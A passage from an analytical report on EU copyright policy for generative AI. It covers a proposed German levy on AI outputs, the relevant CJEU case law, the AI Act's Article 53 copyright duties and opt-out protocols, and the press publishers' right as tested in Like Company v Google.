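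By analogy, these rulings support charging AI providers instead of millions of users, relying on typical use instead of individual proof, and limiting the charge to competing outputs. A charge on all of a general chatbot's revenue would resemble the Spanish levy on discs sold to businesses, because it would cover outputs that harm no author, such as spreadsheet formulas. Testing whether outputs compete is awkward, but it would make the payment easier to defend.

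The analogy is weaker on harm, because a private copy of "Atemlos" may replace a sale of the song, whereas a new AI-generated Schlager competes with it without copying it. Rights holders also can't use *Padawan* to demand payment for training, because the 2019 Copyright Directive provides no compensation under Article 4. The ruling doesn't bind the EU legislature if it creates a separate claim, but if the new law used the words "fair compensation", courts would probably look for harm in the same way.

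Another ruling, *Reprobel* (2015), concerned Belgian levies on printers and photocopying. The collecting society Reprobel had asked Hewlett-Packard for €49.20 for each multifunction printer. The court objected to a lump sum that depended solely on how fast a machine could print, because speed does not show how much people copy in ways that harm rightholders. A fixed fee for every AI system, based on what it can generate rather than how people use it, would be open to a similar objection. A share of revenue from competing outputs would be legally safer.

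*Reprobel* also cast doubt on publishers' shares. Belgium gave publishers half the money, but the court found that they did not hold the reproduction right under the 2001 directive and so suffered no harm from the exception. Publishers could not take part of the authors' compensation unless the authors benefited at least indirectly. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against VG Wort's practice of paying publishers a flat share.

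Article 16 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allows member states to give publishers a share of compensation if an author has transferred or licensed a right to them, but only when the compensation is for using a work under an exception. This would cover a payment for training permitted under an exception. It would probably not cover benefit sharing that does not depend on any use, so the legislature would have to decide separately whether publishers qualify.

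### Free training and the three-step test

The three-step test limits exceptions to copyright, so it applies to the free copying for training, not to the payment. But the payment might help the exception pass the test.

At the 1967 conference that added the three-step test to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, delegates used photocopying as an example. Making a very large number of copies might conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and so be impermissible. A fairly large number for use in industry might be acceptable if the law provided equitable remuneration. A few copies for individual or scientific use might need no payment. Payment can therefore remedy unreasonable prejudice to rights holders (the third step), but not a conflict with normal exploitation (the second).

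Senftleben bases his third justification for the payment on this distinction. He argues that the test should consider the displacement of human work by AI output as well as lost licence fees for training. In his view, imitating ideas and styles does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, but it may unreasonably harm the author. Equitable remuneration can reduce that harm to an acceptable level. Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed similar reasoning in 1999, when it allowed a library to send out copies of articles but required payment. Senftleben thinks a legislature, or even a court, could apply the test in the same way to require a payment on AI outputs.

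Some scholars whom Senftleben cites, including Tim Dornis and Nicola Lucchi, think the exception fails the test when developers use it for generative AI. They can point to the licensing deals, in which labels and publishers now sell permission to train, so training looks like a normal way to exploit a catalogue. If free training therefore fails the second step, a payment cannot fix that. Defenders can answer that the opt-out preserves this market. That holds for a label with an effective opt-out, but not for a lyricist whose words remain on hundreds of other websites. Better opt-outs, which Germany also wants, would therefore help the exception pass this step more than the payment would.

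Competition from AI outputs arguably should not count in the three-step test at all. In 2000 a WTO panel examined an American rule that let many bars and shops play music from radio and television without paying. It asked whether the exempted uses themselves competed with the ways rights holders normally earn money from the right. Copies made for training do not compete with novels for readers. AI outputs may, but the copyright in those novels does not cover outputs that contain nothing recognisable from them.

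On that view, the payment would be a political choice, not a requirement of the test. Szpunar's conclusion that the exception passes the test without any payment supports that view, but the Court of Justice has not decided the question.

### Losing the payment by opting out

Under the German plan, a novelist who opts out of training loses the payment. Initiative Urheberrecht, which wants training to require prior permission, treats an author's right to decide who may use a work as property protected by the German constitution. The plan would pay authors only if they don't use part of that right. But the novelist would keep her other rights, including the right to sue over recognisable copies in outputs, so making her choose between control and payment is not obviously unlawful.

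Whether the payment can fairly exclude authors who opt out depends on its legal basis. Excluding them makes sense if the payment compensates for free training. But competition from AI outputs harms them too, so if the payment compensates for that competition, the EU principle of equal treatment requires a good reason for excluding them.

Limiting the payment to works left open to AI training could be defended because it encourages rights holders to open their works and prevents providers from paying twice. But the risk of paying twice exists only where there is a licence. An illustrator who refuses AI training on principle and sells no licence would still lose the payment. Excluding only works with a paid licence would be easier to defend, though it would give rights holders less reason to leave their works open.

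RAAP could strengthen an objection from excluded authors. In that case, the Court of Justice treated the right to payment for recorded music as intellectual property under the Charter, so the law must define any limits on it clearly and precisely. The European Copyright Society criticises the Court for blurring the difference between limiting a right and deciding who has it. If that criticism is correct, the EU may simply define who qualifies for a new payment. It would be safest to put the eligibility condition in the directive itself rather than leave it to collecting societies.

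The Berne Convention also bars formalities, so authors' enjoyment and exercise of their rights in other member countries may not depend on steps such as registration or a copyright notice. The German condition requires no such step, because an author qualifies by not filing an objection. Authors would presumably have to register with a collecting society to receive the payment, but many countries already require collective management for some payments.

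The ban on formalities is a better argument against the opt-out, since authors have to add a machine-readable notice to keep control over training on their work. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled against a French scheme that allowed the digital sale of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The Court required that authors be effectively informed, and it cited the ban when it discussed how they could withdraw.

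The best defence of the opt-out is that the notice only determines how far an exception extends. The Berne Convention allows states to let newspapers reprint articles on current affairs unless the rights are expressly reserved. It is unsettled whether that narrow rule justifies an opt-out for every kind of work. A payment would at least compensate authors who had never heard of the opt-out.

### Would American rights holders share in the money?

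A payment on AI outputs would probably be compatible with EU and international copyright law if the EU created it as an authors' right. The Berne Convention requires national treatment, meaning a country must give foreign authors the same rights it gives its own. This includes rights the country creates later, with a few exceptions, such as an artist's right to a share when a work is resold. An American novelist could therefore claim the payment even though the United States has no comparable one.

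For performers and record companies, the treaties require national treatment only for the rights listed in them. The EU could probably limit a new payment to performers from countries that offer something similar, as it already limits its database right to makers with a link to the EU. An American singer-songwriter might then be paid for her lyrics but not for her singing.

RAAP concerned an Irish law that gave performers from outside the European Economic Area (EEA) no share of the fees that bars and broadcasters paid for recorded music, even though American record companies could collect those fees. The court held that Ireland could not add this restriction, because the EU directive mentioned performers without restricting their nationality.

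The United States had entered a reservation to the relevant treaty, which reduced what the EU owed American performers under international law. The court held that the reservation did not automatically limit their rights under EU law. Only the EU legislature could limit those rights, though the judges accepted that fair competition in the music business could justify doing so. An AI directive that simply granted payment to "performers" would probably include Americans.

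The European Copyright Society describes several ways to read the judgment, from one that covers only this payment to one that covers all harmonised copyright. It considers it most plausible that only the EU can now decide how to treat foreign rights holders. If so, Germany could not exclude Americans when writing an EU payment into national law.

This could greatly reduce each rights holder's share. In the invented example where 600,000 rights holders receive €30 each, adding 600,000 Americans would cut that to €15. Spending the foreign share on local culture instead would be legally risky. French collecting societies have spent money for recordings first made outside the EU this way, and the European Copyright Society thinks the RAAP judgment puts that practice in question.

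### Trade objections

Thirteen American music organisations have already objected to a European plan to limit such payments. In a joint letter published by SoundExchange (2026), they asked the US Trade Representative to oppose legislation that would reverse RAAP. They say that 21 of the 27 member states pay American artists and rights holders, and that these recipients could lose nearly $300 million a year. The organisations call for pressure on the EU and, if necessary, "targeted enforcement measures". They also note that the EU is already on the Special 301 Watch List, the US government's list of trading partners whose protection of intellectual property concerns it.

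European independent music companies and artists' groups, by contrast, favour reciprocity. In IMPALA's *European artist and label groups support EC action*, they argue that it encourages other countries to improve their laws, and cite Japan's new right to payment for publicly played recordings. A member of the European Parliament warned in *Parliamentary question* (2025) that European performers and small music companies could lose €125 million a year to the United States.

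Virkkunen (2025), replying for the Commission in *Parliamentary question*, promised only to keep assessing the options in light of the EU's treaty obligations and the Charter. The European Commission (2026) has since asked for views on the issue in a call for evidence that also covers AI licensing.

The dispute over recorded music is about who receives money, but a payment on AI outputs would also raise the issue of who pays. American technology companies would probably pay much of it, so Washington would still have some objections even if American authors were included.

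Digital taxes are a closer comparison on that point. In 2019 the US Trade Representative found that France's 3% tax on certain online revenues discriminated against American companies. In 2020 it announced 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, then suspended them. The EU could reply that a payment on outputs would apply equally to European providers such as Mistral and that some of the money would go to American creators. That reply would be less convincing if the law exempted smaller providers, since one American complaint about the French tax was that its revenue thresholds spared most French companies.

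## What does the AI Act require on copyright, and what would Germany add?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, already requires American AI companies that offer models in Europe to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Germany also wants them to prove that they complied with EU copyright law. That would be much harder, because a company can have a sound policy and still copy works it had no right to copy.

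### Who has to do what under Article 53

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the provider identifies and respects opt-outs under the 2019 Copyright Directive, including through state-of-the-art technology. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

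Both duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It is unclear whether specialised music models qualify. Suno's model generates sung words, but it performs only one kind of task. If that makes it too narrow to count as general-purpose, Suno does not have to provide a policy or a summary, even though Schwarzkopp names it among the services that would owe the German payment.

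The Hamburg start-up that rents a language model for its lyric-writing app is not the provider of that model. If it trains the model further, it counts as a new provider under the Commission's guidelines only when that training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The Act exempts most open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model, but it still requires the copyright policy and the training summary. Keeping those two requirements makes sense because anyone can download an open model's parameters without learning which books the developer copied.

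The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the guidelines, these providers are not expected to retrain old models, or to reconstruct records where that would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

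The AI Act's requirement to "put in place a policy" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission has approved the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and its copyright chapter took effect on 2 August 2025 (European Parliament, 2026). During drafting, the chapter shrank from eleven measures to six in the third draft (Slaughter and May, *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*), and the final version has five.

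Signatories first agree to write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make somebody responsible for it. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish a summary.

They promise to copy only what they can lawfully access when they crawl the web. They may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, which would rule out the way Suno took recordings from YouTube. They must also skip websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

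The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* says signatories promise to follow robots.txt, including any later version that the IETF, a standards body, shows to be workable for both AI companies and rights holders. The shared AI-training rule submitted to the IETF in October 2026 might eventually qualify, and signatories would then have to follow it. They also commit to following other suitable machine-readable signals.

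Signatories also commit to using proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright, and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms. This could stop a chatbot from reciting the lyrics of "Atemlos", but not from writing a new Schlager that competes with it.

Finally, signatories must name a contact for rights holders and accept electronic complaints. The company itself handles the complaint, and the Code does not entitle the complainant to any particular result.

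The rules on access and opt-outs cover crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. Under the third draft, signatories were also expected to make reasonable efforts to find out how other people's datasets had been collected, but the final text omits this. A developer that downloads a finished dataset can therefore keep most of these promises without checking whether whoever compiled it respected opt-outs. Copyright law still applies to the download, at least if it takes place in the EU.

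By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. Companies outside the Code still have the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. The Commission says that the AI Office supervises them in the same way as signatories.

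### How much the training summary reveals

The Commission published the template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must describe the public and private datasets they used and list all the large public ones. For material scraped from the web, they must name their crawlers, state the collection period and describe the types of content. They must also list the top 10% of domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken.

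A large developer that scraped five million domains would list 500,000 of them. The list would probably include a major newspaper or a big lyrics site, but not a novelist's own website with three sample chapters. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scraped the same five million would name only 1,000.

Even a listed domain is weak evidence that a particular work was used. A crawler may have visited a newspaper's site without copying a given article, or the developer may have filtered the article out before training. The Commission recommends that providers give rights holders more information, on request, about the use of their works on particular domains. An illustrator could then ask about her own portfolio site, though the provider could choose not to answer, and any answer would not cover copies of her pictures on other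 people's sites.

The template is limited to this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets, which can include a developer's choice of sources. Rights holders would need the same information for a lawsuit, so the less developers disclose, the more rights holders have to prove on their own. The European Commission acknowledges this by promising to explore further ways to help rights holders get the information they need to license and enforce their rights.

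### The unfinished list of opt-out signals

A developer that wants to respect opt-outs has to know which signals to look for. The Commission therefore consulted on a list of signals from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 (CADE, *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*). It planned to combine the answers with a 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office (consultation text reproduced by Open Future, 2026). Listed signals should be state of the art, technically implementable and widely adopted by rights holders (Knowledgespeak, *European Commission launches consultation on text and data mining opt-out protocols*).

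CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and exposed strong disagreement. A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not resolve it. Wham wrote in September that participants from all sides had objected and that the Commission had postponed the second workshop. Wham also complained that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations. The complaint comes from one of those associations, but agreement will be hard to reach without the companies that run the crawlers.

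One of the disputed protocols, TDMRep, came from French publishers. A website sets a flag to 1 to reserve its rights and can link to a file with conditions, such as a duty to pay. Wham objects that the flag adds nothing to robots.txt and that the two can conflict, for example when a site sets the flag but its robots.txt file allows OpenAI's crawler. A rule that any reservation takes priority would settle most of these conflicts, but it would also exclude some works whose owners meant to allow training. Wham has a stronger case against the linked files, because a crawler cannot easily turn legal conditions into a decision about whether to copy.

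Another protocol, CAWG, puts the reservation in an image's metadata. It builds on a standard for recording a picture's origin and edits. Wham points out that a camera's digital signature does not show who owns the copyright, and that attaching personal identities to pictures could endanger journalists and dissidents. Picture agencies nevertheless want some form of metadata on the list, and their association, CEPIC, asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata, a set of description fields that photographers already use. Platforms often delete these fields, but that is a poor reason to let developers ignore them when they are still there.

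The European Commission was also finishing a study on a register of opt-outs that would use digital fingerprints. Software would calculate a fingerprint from the content of a picture or song and compare it with those in the register, so it could recognise an opted-out work even on someone else's website. Of all the options, this comes closest to Germany's wish for opt-outs that are easy to make and possible to check.

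The Commission acknowledges that the Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret Article 4(3), so a finished list would not settle which opt-outs are legally valid. If the Court accepted opt-outs written in ordinary website terms, a developer that followed every protocol on the list could satisfy the AI Office and still infringe copyright by ignoring those terms.

### What the AI Office can enforce

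The AI Office has had full enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to correct a failure. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are strong, but the AI Office's task is limited. Under Recital 108 of the Act, it checks whether providers have met their duties without examining the training data work by work. If a novelist complained that a developer had ignored her opt-out, the office could investigate whether the company's crawlers follow robots.txt in general, and a pattern of similar complaints might persuade it to do so. It would not normally decide whether the company had copied her novel unlawfully, so she would have to take that dispute to court.

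### Does the duty follow a model trained abroad?

Article 53 does not specify where training must have taken place for the copyright policy requirement to apply, but under Recital 106, every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply, regardless of the country in which the copying for training occurred. The stated reason is that no company should gain a competitive advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

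The objection starts from the premise that copyright is territorial. A developer that copies works in California needs no EU exception and so has no EU opt-outs to respect, which means a policy to comply with EU copyright law would seem to require nothing of it. Recitals cannot create duties of their own, and the Court of Justice does not let them override the wording of an article. On this view, the legislature tried to extend copyright beyond the EU's borders through a recital, which cannot have that effect.

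Supporters can reply that Article 53 regulates a product sold in Europe, and that local law still determines whether copying abroad is lawful. The EU often makes market access depend on what happened elsewhere. It bars some cosmetics from sale because companies tested their ingredients on animals, even where those tests were lawful. The wording of Article 53 also allows this reading. It refers to opt-outs that rights holders have expressed, and a crawler run from California can read a robots.txt file on a server in Munich as easily as one run from Berlin.

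The supporters' reading is better, because otherwise a provider could escape much of Article 53(1)(c) by choosing where to train. Under that reading, if a Californian developer ignores the novelist's opt-out, the AI Office may be able to act against the company. But American law would still apply to a copyright claim over the copying itself, as in the Suno case.

The Court of Justice may leave the question of protection against training outside the EU open for some time. Szpunar discusses it in the part of his opinion that he calls hypothetical, which deals with questions he considers inadmissible in that case.

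### What Germany would change

Germany's demand for proof of compliance, as Cornelißen summarises it, would apply wherever the training took place, like recital 106. Moving that idea into a binding article would be one real change, and it would end most of the argument about the legal effect of a recital.

The larger change under the German plan is that a provider would apparently have to show that its training met EU standards, whereas today it must show that it has a copyright policy and follows it. In the novelist's case, the developer would need to give the regulator records of what happened to her books, because a well-written policy and a crawler that generally obeys robots.txt would no longer be enough.

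The proposal might also shift the burden of proof in lawsuits, which normally lies with the novelist. German courts can already require a defendant to explain facts that only it knows, but usually only after the claimant has produced some concrete indication to support the claim. It is unclear from the reports whether Germany wants to change the burden of proof in court or only require providers to submit evidence to an authority. An authority could keep a model off the market, while a change in court would help the novelist win damages if EU or German law also gave her a claim over the copying abroad.

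Switzerland is considering a similar shift. In *KI und Urheberrecht*, the lawyer Martin Steiger (2026) reports that an official of the Swiss intellectual property institute presented plans in October for payment, a licensing duty and a reversed burden of proof. Biga considers a presumption of use and a duty to license every item major barriers to AI development. The cost to a company would depend heavily on its records. A company that logged its crawls could answer many claims with a database search, while one that bought unlabelled data years ago might be unable to answer any.

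To keep useful records, a developer could start with the crawl, saving the address and download time of every page and a copy of the site's robots.txt file as it stood that day. It could store a fingerprint of each file so that others could later check whether a particular song was in the collection without receiving the collection. It could produce the contracts for licensed material. If somebody else compiled a dataset, the developer would need the compiler's records, which may include only a list of links.

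An independent auditor could inspect these records in confidence, which would protect trade secrets better than publication, but could not check everything by hand. If an auditor drew 10,000 images at random from a collection the size of LAION's, which has 5.85 billion, and found no ignored opt-outs, the true error rate would very probably be below 0.03%. That would be an impressive result for a regulator, but up to about 1.75 million images could still have been copied wrongly. A photographer would therefore learn almost nothing about her own pictures from the audit. She would need a search tool that compared them with the collection.

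The hardest part is deciding how much proof to require. No developer of a large model could honestly prove that its training data contained no reserved lyrics copied from fan pages, so if the law demanded that proof, Europe might lose access to most large models. Developers could meet a standard of reasonable care, but some reserved lyrics might stay in the training data. A workable law would probably require developers to take reasonable care and to give a specific answer when somebody asks about an identified work.

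The AI Act already makes an allowance for providers that cannot reconstruct their records for older models. A strict duty of proof without a similar allowance could force a company that had respected every opt-out to withdraw a model because of missing records.

### Why the AI Act cannot supply the payment

Article 53 does not entitle authors to payment. A provider that respects every opt-out and publishes the required summary owes nothing to a novelist who did not opt out. If a provider breaks the rules, any fine goes into public funds, and the Act does not give the novelist a claim of her own. She might argue under national law that Article 53 is partly meant to protect her and that a breach entitles her to damages, but that would be difficult because the Act leaves enforcement of these duties to the Commission. To seek payment, she has to rely on copyright law.

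The Commission could not introduce a payment on outputs by revising the Code of Practice or the template, because both only help providers carry out duties already in the Act. The payment would need new legislation to create the claim and specify who owes it. That legislation would also have to cover a different set of companies, because Article 53 applies to developers that supply models, whereas Germany wants to charge providers of generative AI services. The Hamburg start-up could therefore owe the payment without having to publish a training summary, while a developer that only gives away model weights could have to publish a summary but not owe the payment.

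Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable way. If the marks survived editing and uploading, a collecting society could use them to estimate how many of the tracks on a streaming service came from AI. The marks would not show which of those tracks had replaced a song by a person.

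## What would change for news publishers whose articles AI systems summarise?

A newspaper can lose readers to a chatbot whose developer never trained on its articles. To answer a question about this morning's news, an AI search service fetches current articles when the user asks, often months after the model's training ended. Opting out of training does not stop this retrieval. The German statement covers news summaries separately from the payment on outputs and proposes much less for them.

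### How an article becomes an answer

Suppose a commuter asks a chatbot why trains between Hamburg and Berlin are late. The system turns the question into search queries, searches an index of web pages and picks a few recent articles. It adds passages from these articles to the model's input, and the model generates an answer, often with links to the sources. The model's weights do not change. If a newspaper corrects its report at noon, an answer at one o'clock can include the correction. A model working from training data alone could not mention the delay.

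Search engines have also always copied articles, but they mostly sent readers on to the publisher. Schrepel notes that Advocate General Szpunar's opinion describes this exchange of crawling for traffic as the bargain on which the web rested. A commuter who learns about a signal failure from a chatbot's summary of a newspaper article sees none of the newspaper's advertising or subscription offers, although the newspaper paid for the reporting.

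Publishers cannot easily refuse to have their articles summarised. The shared robots.txt rule that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI plan to follow covers only AI training, as KIberblick points out. A publisher can try to block the crawlers that fetch pages for chatbots, but Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine.

### The press publishers' right and its record

Article 15 of the 2019 Copyright Directive gives press publishers established in the EU the exclusive right to decide whether online services may copy their publications or make them available to the public. This right is separate from the journalist's copyright, so a publisher can sue without proving that it acquired the rights in each article. It does not cover hyperlinks, individual words or "very short extracts", and the directive sets no word limit for such extracts. The right lasts two years from the January after publication.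 Publishers must give authors an appropriate share of the income, which German law sets at no less than a third.

Germany had introduced a similar right in 2013, with poor results. The law was meant to make search engines pay for previews of articles. In 2014 Google announced that it would show only headlines for publishers that insisted on payment. Axel Springer insisted on payment for some of its sites, but gave in after about two weeks, reporting that traffic from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40%. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that nobody could enforce the law, because Germany had not notified the Commission of the draft.

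The present right took effect in Germany in June 2021. Corint Media, a collecting society for publishers and broadcasters, asked Google for €420 million for 2022. Google offered €3.2 million, less than 1% of that. In 2023 they agreed that Google would provisionally pay €3.2 million a year while the arbitration board at the patent office considered the dispute.

Other countries report similar difficulties. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025) is a draft summary of the experience of 19 member states. Eight knew of no licences under the right. One unnamed online service had agreements covering more than 5,000 publications in 24 countries, but the summary gives no prices. Publishers and others in several states complained that services withheld the data needed to work out fair remuneration. In one state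 the culture ministry rejected a collecting society's proposed tariffs, several publishers withdrew, and the society asked the state to revoke its authorisation. So the right has led to contracts, some on the services' standard terms, but there is little sign that it lets publishers bargain over price.

### Like Company v Google

The Hungarian website balatonkornyeke.hu publishes free articles about Lake Balaton, funded by advertising. In July 2023 it reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a special pool measuring 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and mentioned critics of the plan. None of this was in the article. The figures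 are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

The site's owner, Like Company, sued Google in Budapest over the use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. According to Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026), the company argued that the summary was so thorough that users no longer needed to visit the site, which reduced its traffic and advertising income. It relied on the press publishers' right and did not claim copyright in the articles.

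In April 2025 the Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice. Two concern whether training on press articles falls within the publisher's reproduction right and whether the TDM exception permits it. The other two concern whether a chatbot's answers can reproduce the articles or make them available to the public. The Court heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. When one judge asked whether Google accepted that memorisation was a risk, the company's lawyer replied that it could not be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but that nothing showed the model had reproduced particular articles, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

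Szpunar's opinion of 3 November focuses on the chatbot's answers. He considers retrieval an online use of the articles, so the press publishers' right can apply. In his view, a chatbot can infringe that right by accessing articles unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall or a technical barrier against scraping. It can also infringe the right by giving an answer that recognisably reuses so much of an article's form of expression that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot that systematically gives such answers will normally also be making the article available to the public.

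According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly consent to chatbots using them. Advocate General Szpunar rejected that argument, partly because blocking the crawlers could affect how a site appears in search results.

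Like Company may still lose. Rijo reports that Szpunar thinks the company's one example probably does not meet the test. The pool and critics in that example were invented, so they cannot have been copied from the article.

Even if the judges follow Szpunar's opinion, it will not help publishers much when a commuter asks an AI system why trains are late. An answer that says a signal failure has delayed trains since six o'clock repeats only facts, which anyone may do, but it removes the reason to visit the newspaper as effectively as a copied paragraph would. Szpunar rightly does not want to give publishers a monopoly on news, which would let the first newspaper to report the signal failure stop its rivals from mentioning it. Paraphrasing alone does not protect a provider, since a slightly reworded answer can still follow the article's expression. But a provider would owe nothing if its system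 moved far enough from that expression, even if the newspaper lost many readers.

The judges are now deliberating and have not set a date for the judgment.

### How many readers do publishers lose?

Szpunar's opinion contains almost no data on how AI summaries affect news publishers. Schrepel found only one relevant figure in it, a marketing website's statistic on searches that end without a click, and Google disputes that figure. Better studies exist, but the main ones rely largely on American data.

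In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults with their consent. They made 68,879 Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative.

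Google also shows summaries more often for full questions, such as how long to boil an egg, which a few lines can answer, so these searches might lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. Even if summaries caused the whole difference, they appeared in only 18% of searches, so clicks would fall from 15% of all visits to about 13.7% (0.82 × 15 + 0.18 × 8), a loss of roughly 8%. The study also covered all kinds of searches, not just news.

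A survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association of American publishers, points to a loss of similar size. Among 19 members, the median year-on-year fall in visits from Google Search was 10% over eight weeks in May and June 2025, and 7% for news brands. The sample is very small, and the association's members have an interest in the result.

Chartbeat, which sells audience measurement to publishers, recorded a much larger fall. Its figures, published by the Reuters Institute in Oxford in January 2026, show that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites dropped by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. (Google has funded some of the institute's work.) But traffic was unusually high in November 2024 because of the American presidential election. It is also impossible to tell from the data how much of the fall was due to AI summaries rather than changes in Google's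 rankings or in people's interest in news.

A loss of 7% to 10% therefore seems a reasonable estimate for mid-2025, and the figure is probably higher now because AI answers have spread since then. However, none of these studies isolates the effect of AI or measures how much income German publishers lost.

### Competition cases against Google

Szpunar believes his interpretation leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replies that the two sides risk different losses if they fail to agree. A publisher that blocks Google's crawlers may lose the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another newspaper. Axel Springer's two weeks without previews in 2014 support Schrepel's argument. A publisher with exclusive reporting is in a stronger position, but most newspapers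 covering routine news, such as a train delay, offer nothing that their rivals lack.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was abusing a dominant position. It concerns AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, and AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. The Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles for these services without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Google Search. If it finds an abuse, it can order Google to stop and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

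Such cases can take years, as one in France has. In 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate with publishers in good faith. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying, and another €250 million in 2024 for breaking commitments the company had since made. In the 2024 decision, the authority also objected that Google had used press articles for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, without telling publishers. Germany's competition authority ended its own case about Google's News Showcase licensing programme in 2022, after Google changed the terms.

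A right to refuse AI summaries and still appear in search results would address the problem Schrepel describes more directly than changing copyright law would. It would help large publishers most, because if a local newspaper in Lüneburg refused, a chatbot could usually find the same facts elsewhere.

### What Germany's plan could do for publishers

Cornelißen reports that Germany wants an examination of whether EU copyright law has gaps when AI systems search for current articles and summarise them, and whether publishers can enforce the press publishers' right. The press accounts mention no specific remedy.

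The most obvious gap in publishers' protection is that a summary can give all of an article's facts in new words. Extending the publishers' right to facts would close this gap but would do serious harm, since newspapers constantly rely on each other's reporting. Better enforcement looks more promising. Belgium, for example, has a procedure for negotiations between publishers and online services, supervised by a public authority. In an opinion of 19 November, Advocate General Szpunar considers such a procedure compatible with EU law and accepts that states can make services hand over the information needed to set a payment. But publishers must remain free to refuse the use or allow it for free, and both sides must be free not to sign, according to *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). He refers to a judgment of May 2026 in a case involving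 Meta. If the Court agrees, Germany could make Google negotiate but could not guarantee publishers any money under the present directive.

The payment on outputs might provide that money. The rule that facts are free would not prevent it, because the payment would not depend on copying. A summary read instead of an article competes with human work. A one-line answer about the signal failure would probably fail Senftleben's originality test, but a report of several paragraphs might pass.

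Eligibility is a bigger obstacle, because many publishers opt out of training. The Reuters Institute found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawler at the end of 2023. A newspaper that opts out of training would get nothing from the fund, even if chatbots summarised its articles every day. To qualify, it would have to give up the chance to sell training licences like those Axel Springer and News Corp have sold. The Lüneburg newspaper would have little to lose, since no AI company is likely to offer it a licence.

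The legislation would also have to specify whether publishers count as rights holders. After the *Reprobel* ruling, they could not rely on receiving part of a payment meant for authors, so the money for a news article might go only to the journalist. Even with a share of their own, publishers might not receive much. In the earlier invented example, €18 million a year was left for all rights holders in the EU. If press publishers got 20% of that, they would share €3.6 million a year, barely more than Google provisionally agreed to pay Corint each year for Germany alone.

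Retrieval also makes more precise payment possible. Nobody can easily tell how much one novel contributed to a chatbot's detective story, but an AI search service has to identify the pages it fetches. If it logged them, the records could show, for example, that one newspaper's report on train delays was used in 40,000 answers, and a licence could set a price for each use. Access to those logs might be worth more to publishers than a share of a general fund.

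## Who would gain and who would lose from a payment on AI outputs?

Although newspapers can count the visitors they lose to chatbots, illustrators rarely learn why a client stopped hiring them. Researchers have therefore only begun to measure the losses at issue in the debate over who deserves compensation.

Most interest groups took their positions months before the German statement became public, and neither Cornelißen nor Schwarzkopp quotes a reaction to it. The closest are two responses to the call for legislation that 15 culture ministers made on 20 November. Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, reports that GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, called the ministers' move a significant step against the "theft" of protected works by AI, and that GESAC, the umbrella organisation of European authors' societies,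 saw it as a strong signal. Neither was commenting on a payment on outputs, or on a scheme that would pay nothing to members who opt out.

### How much work has AI displaced?

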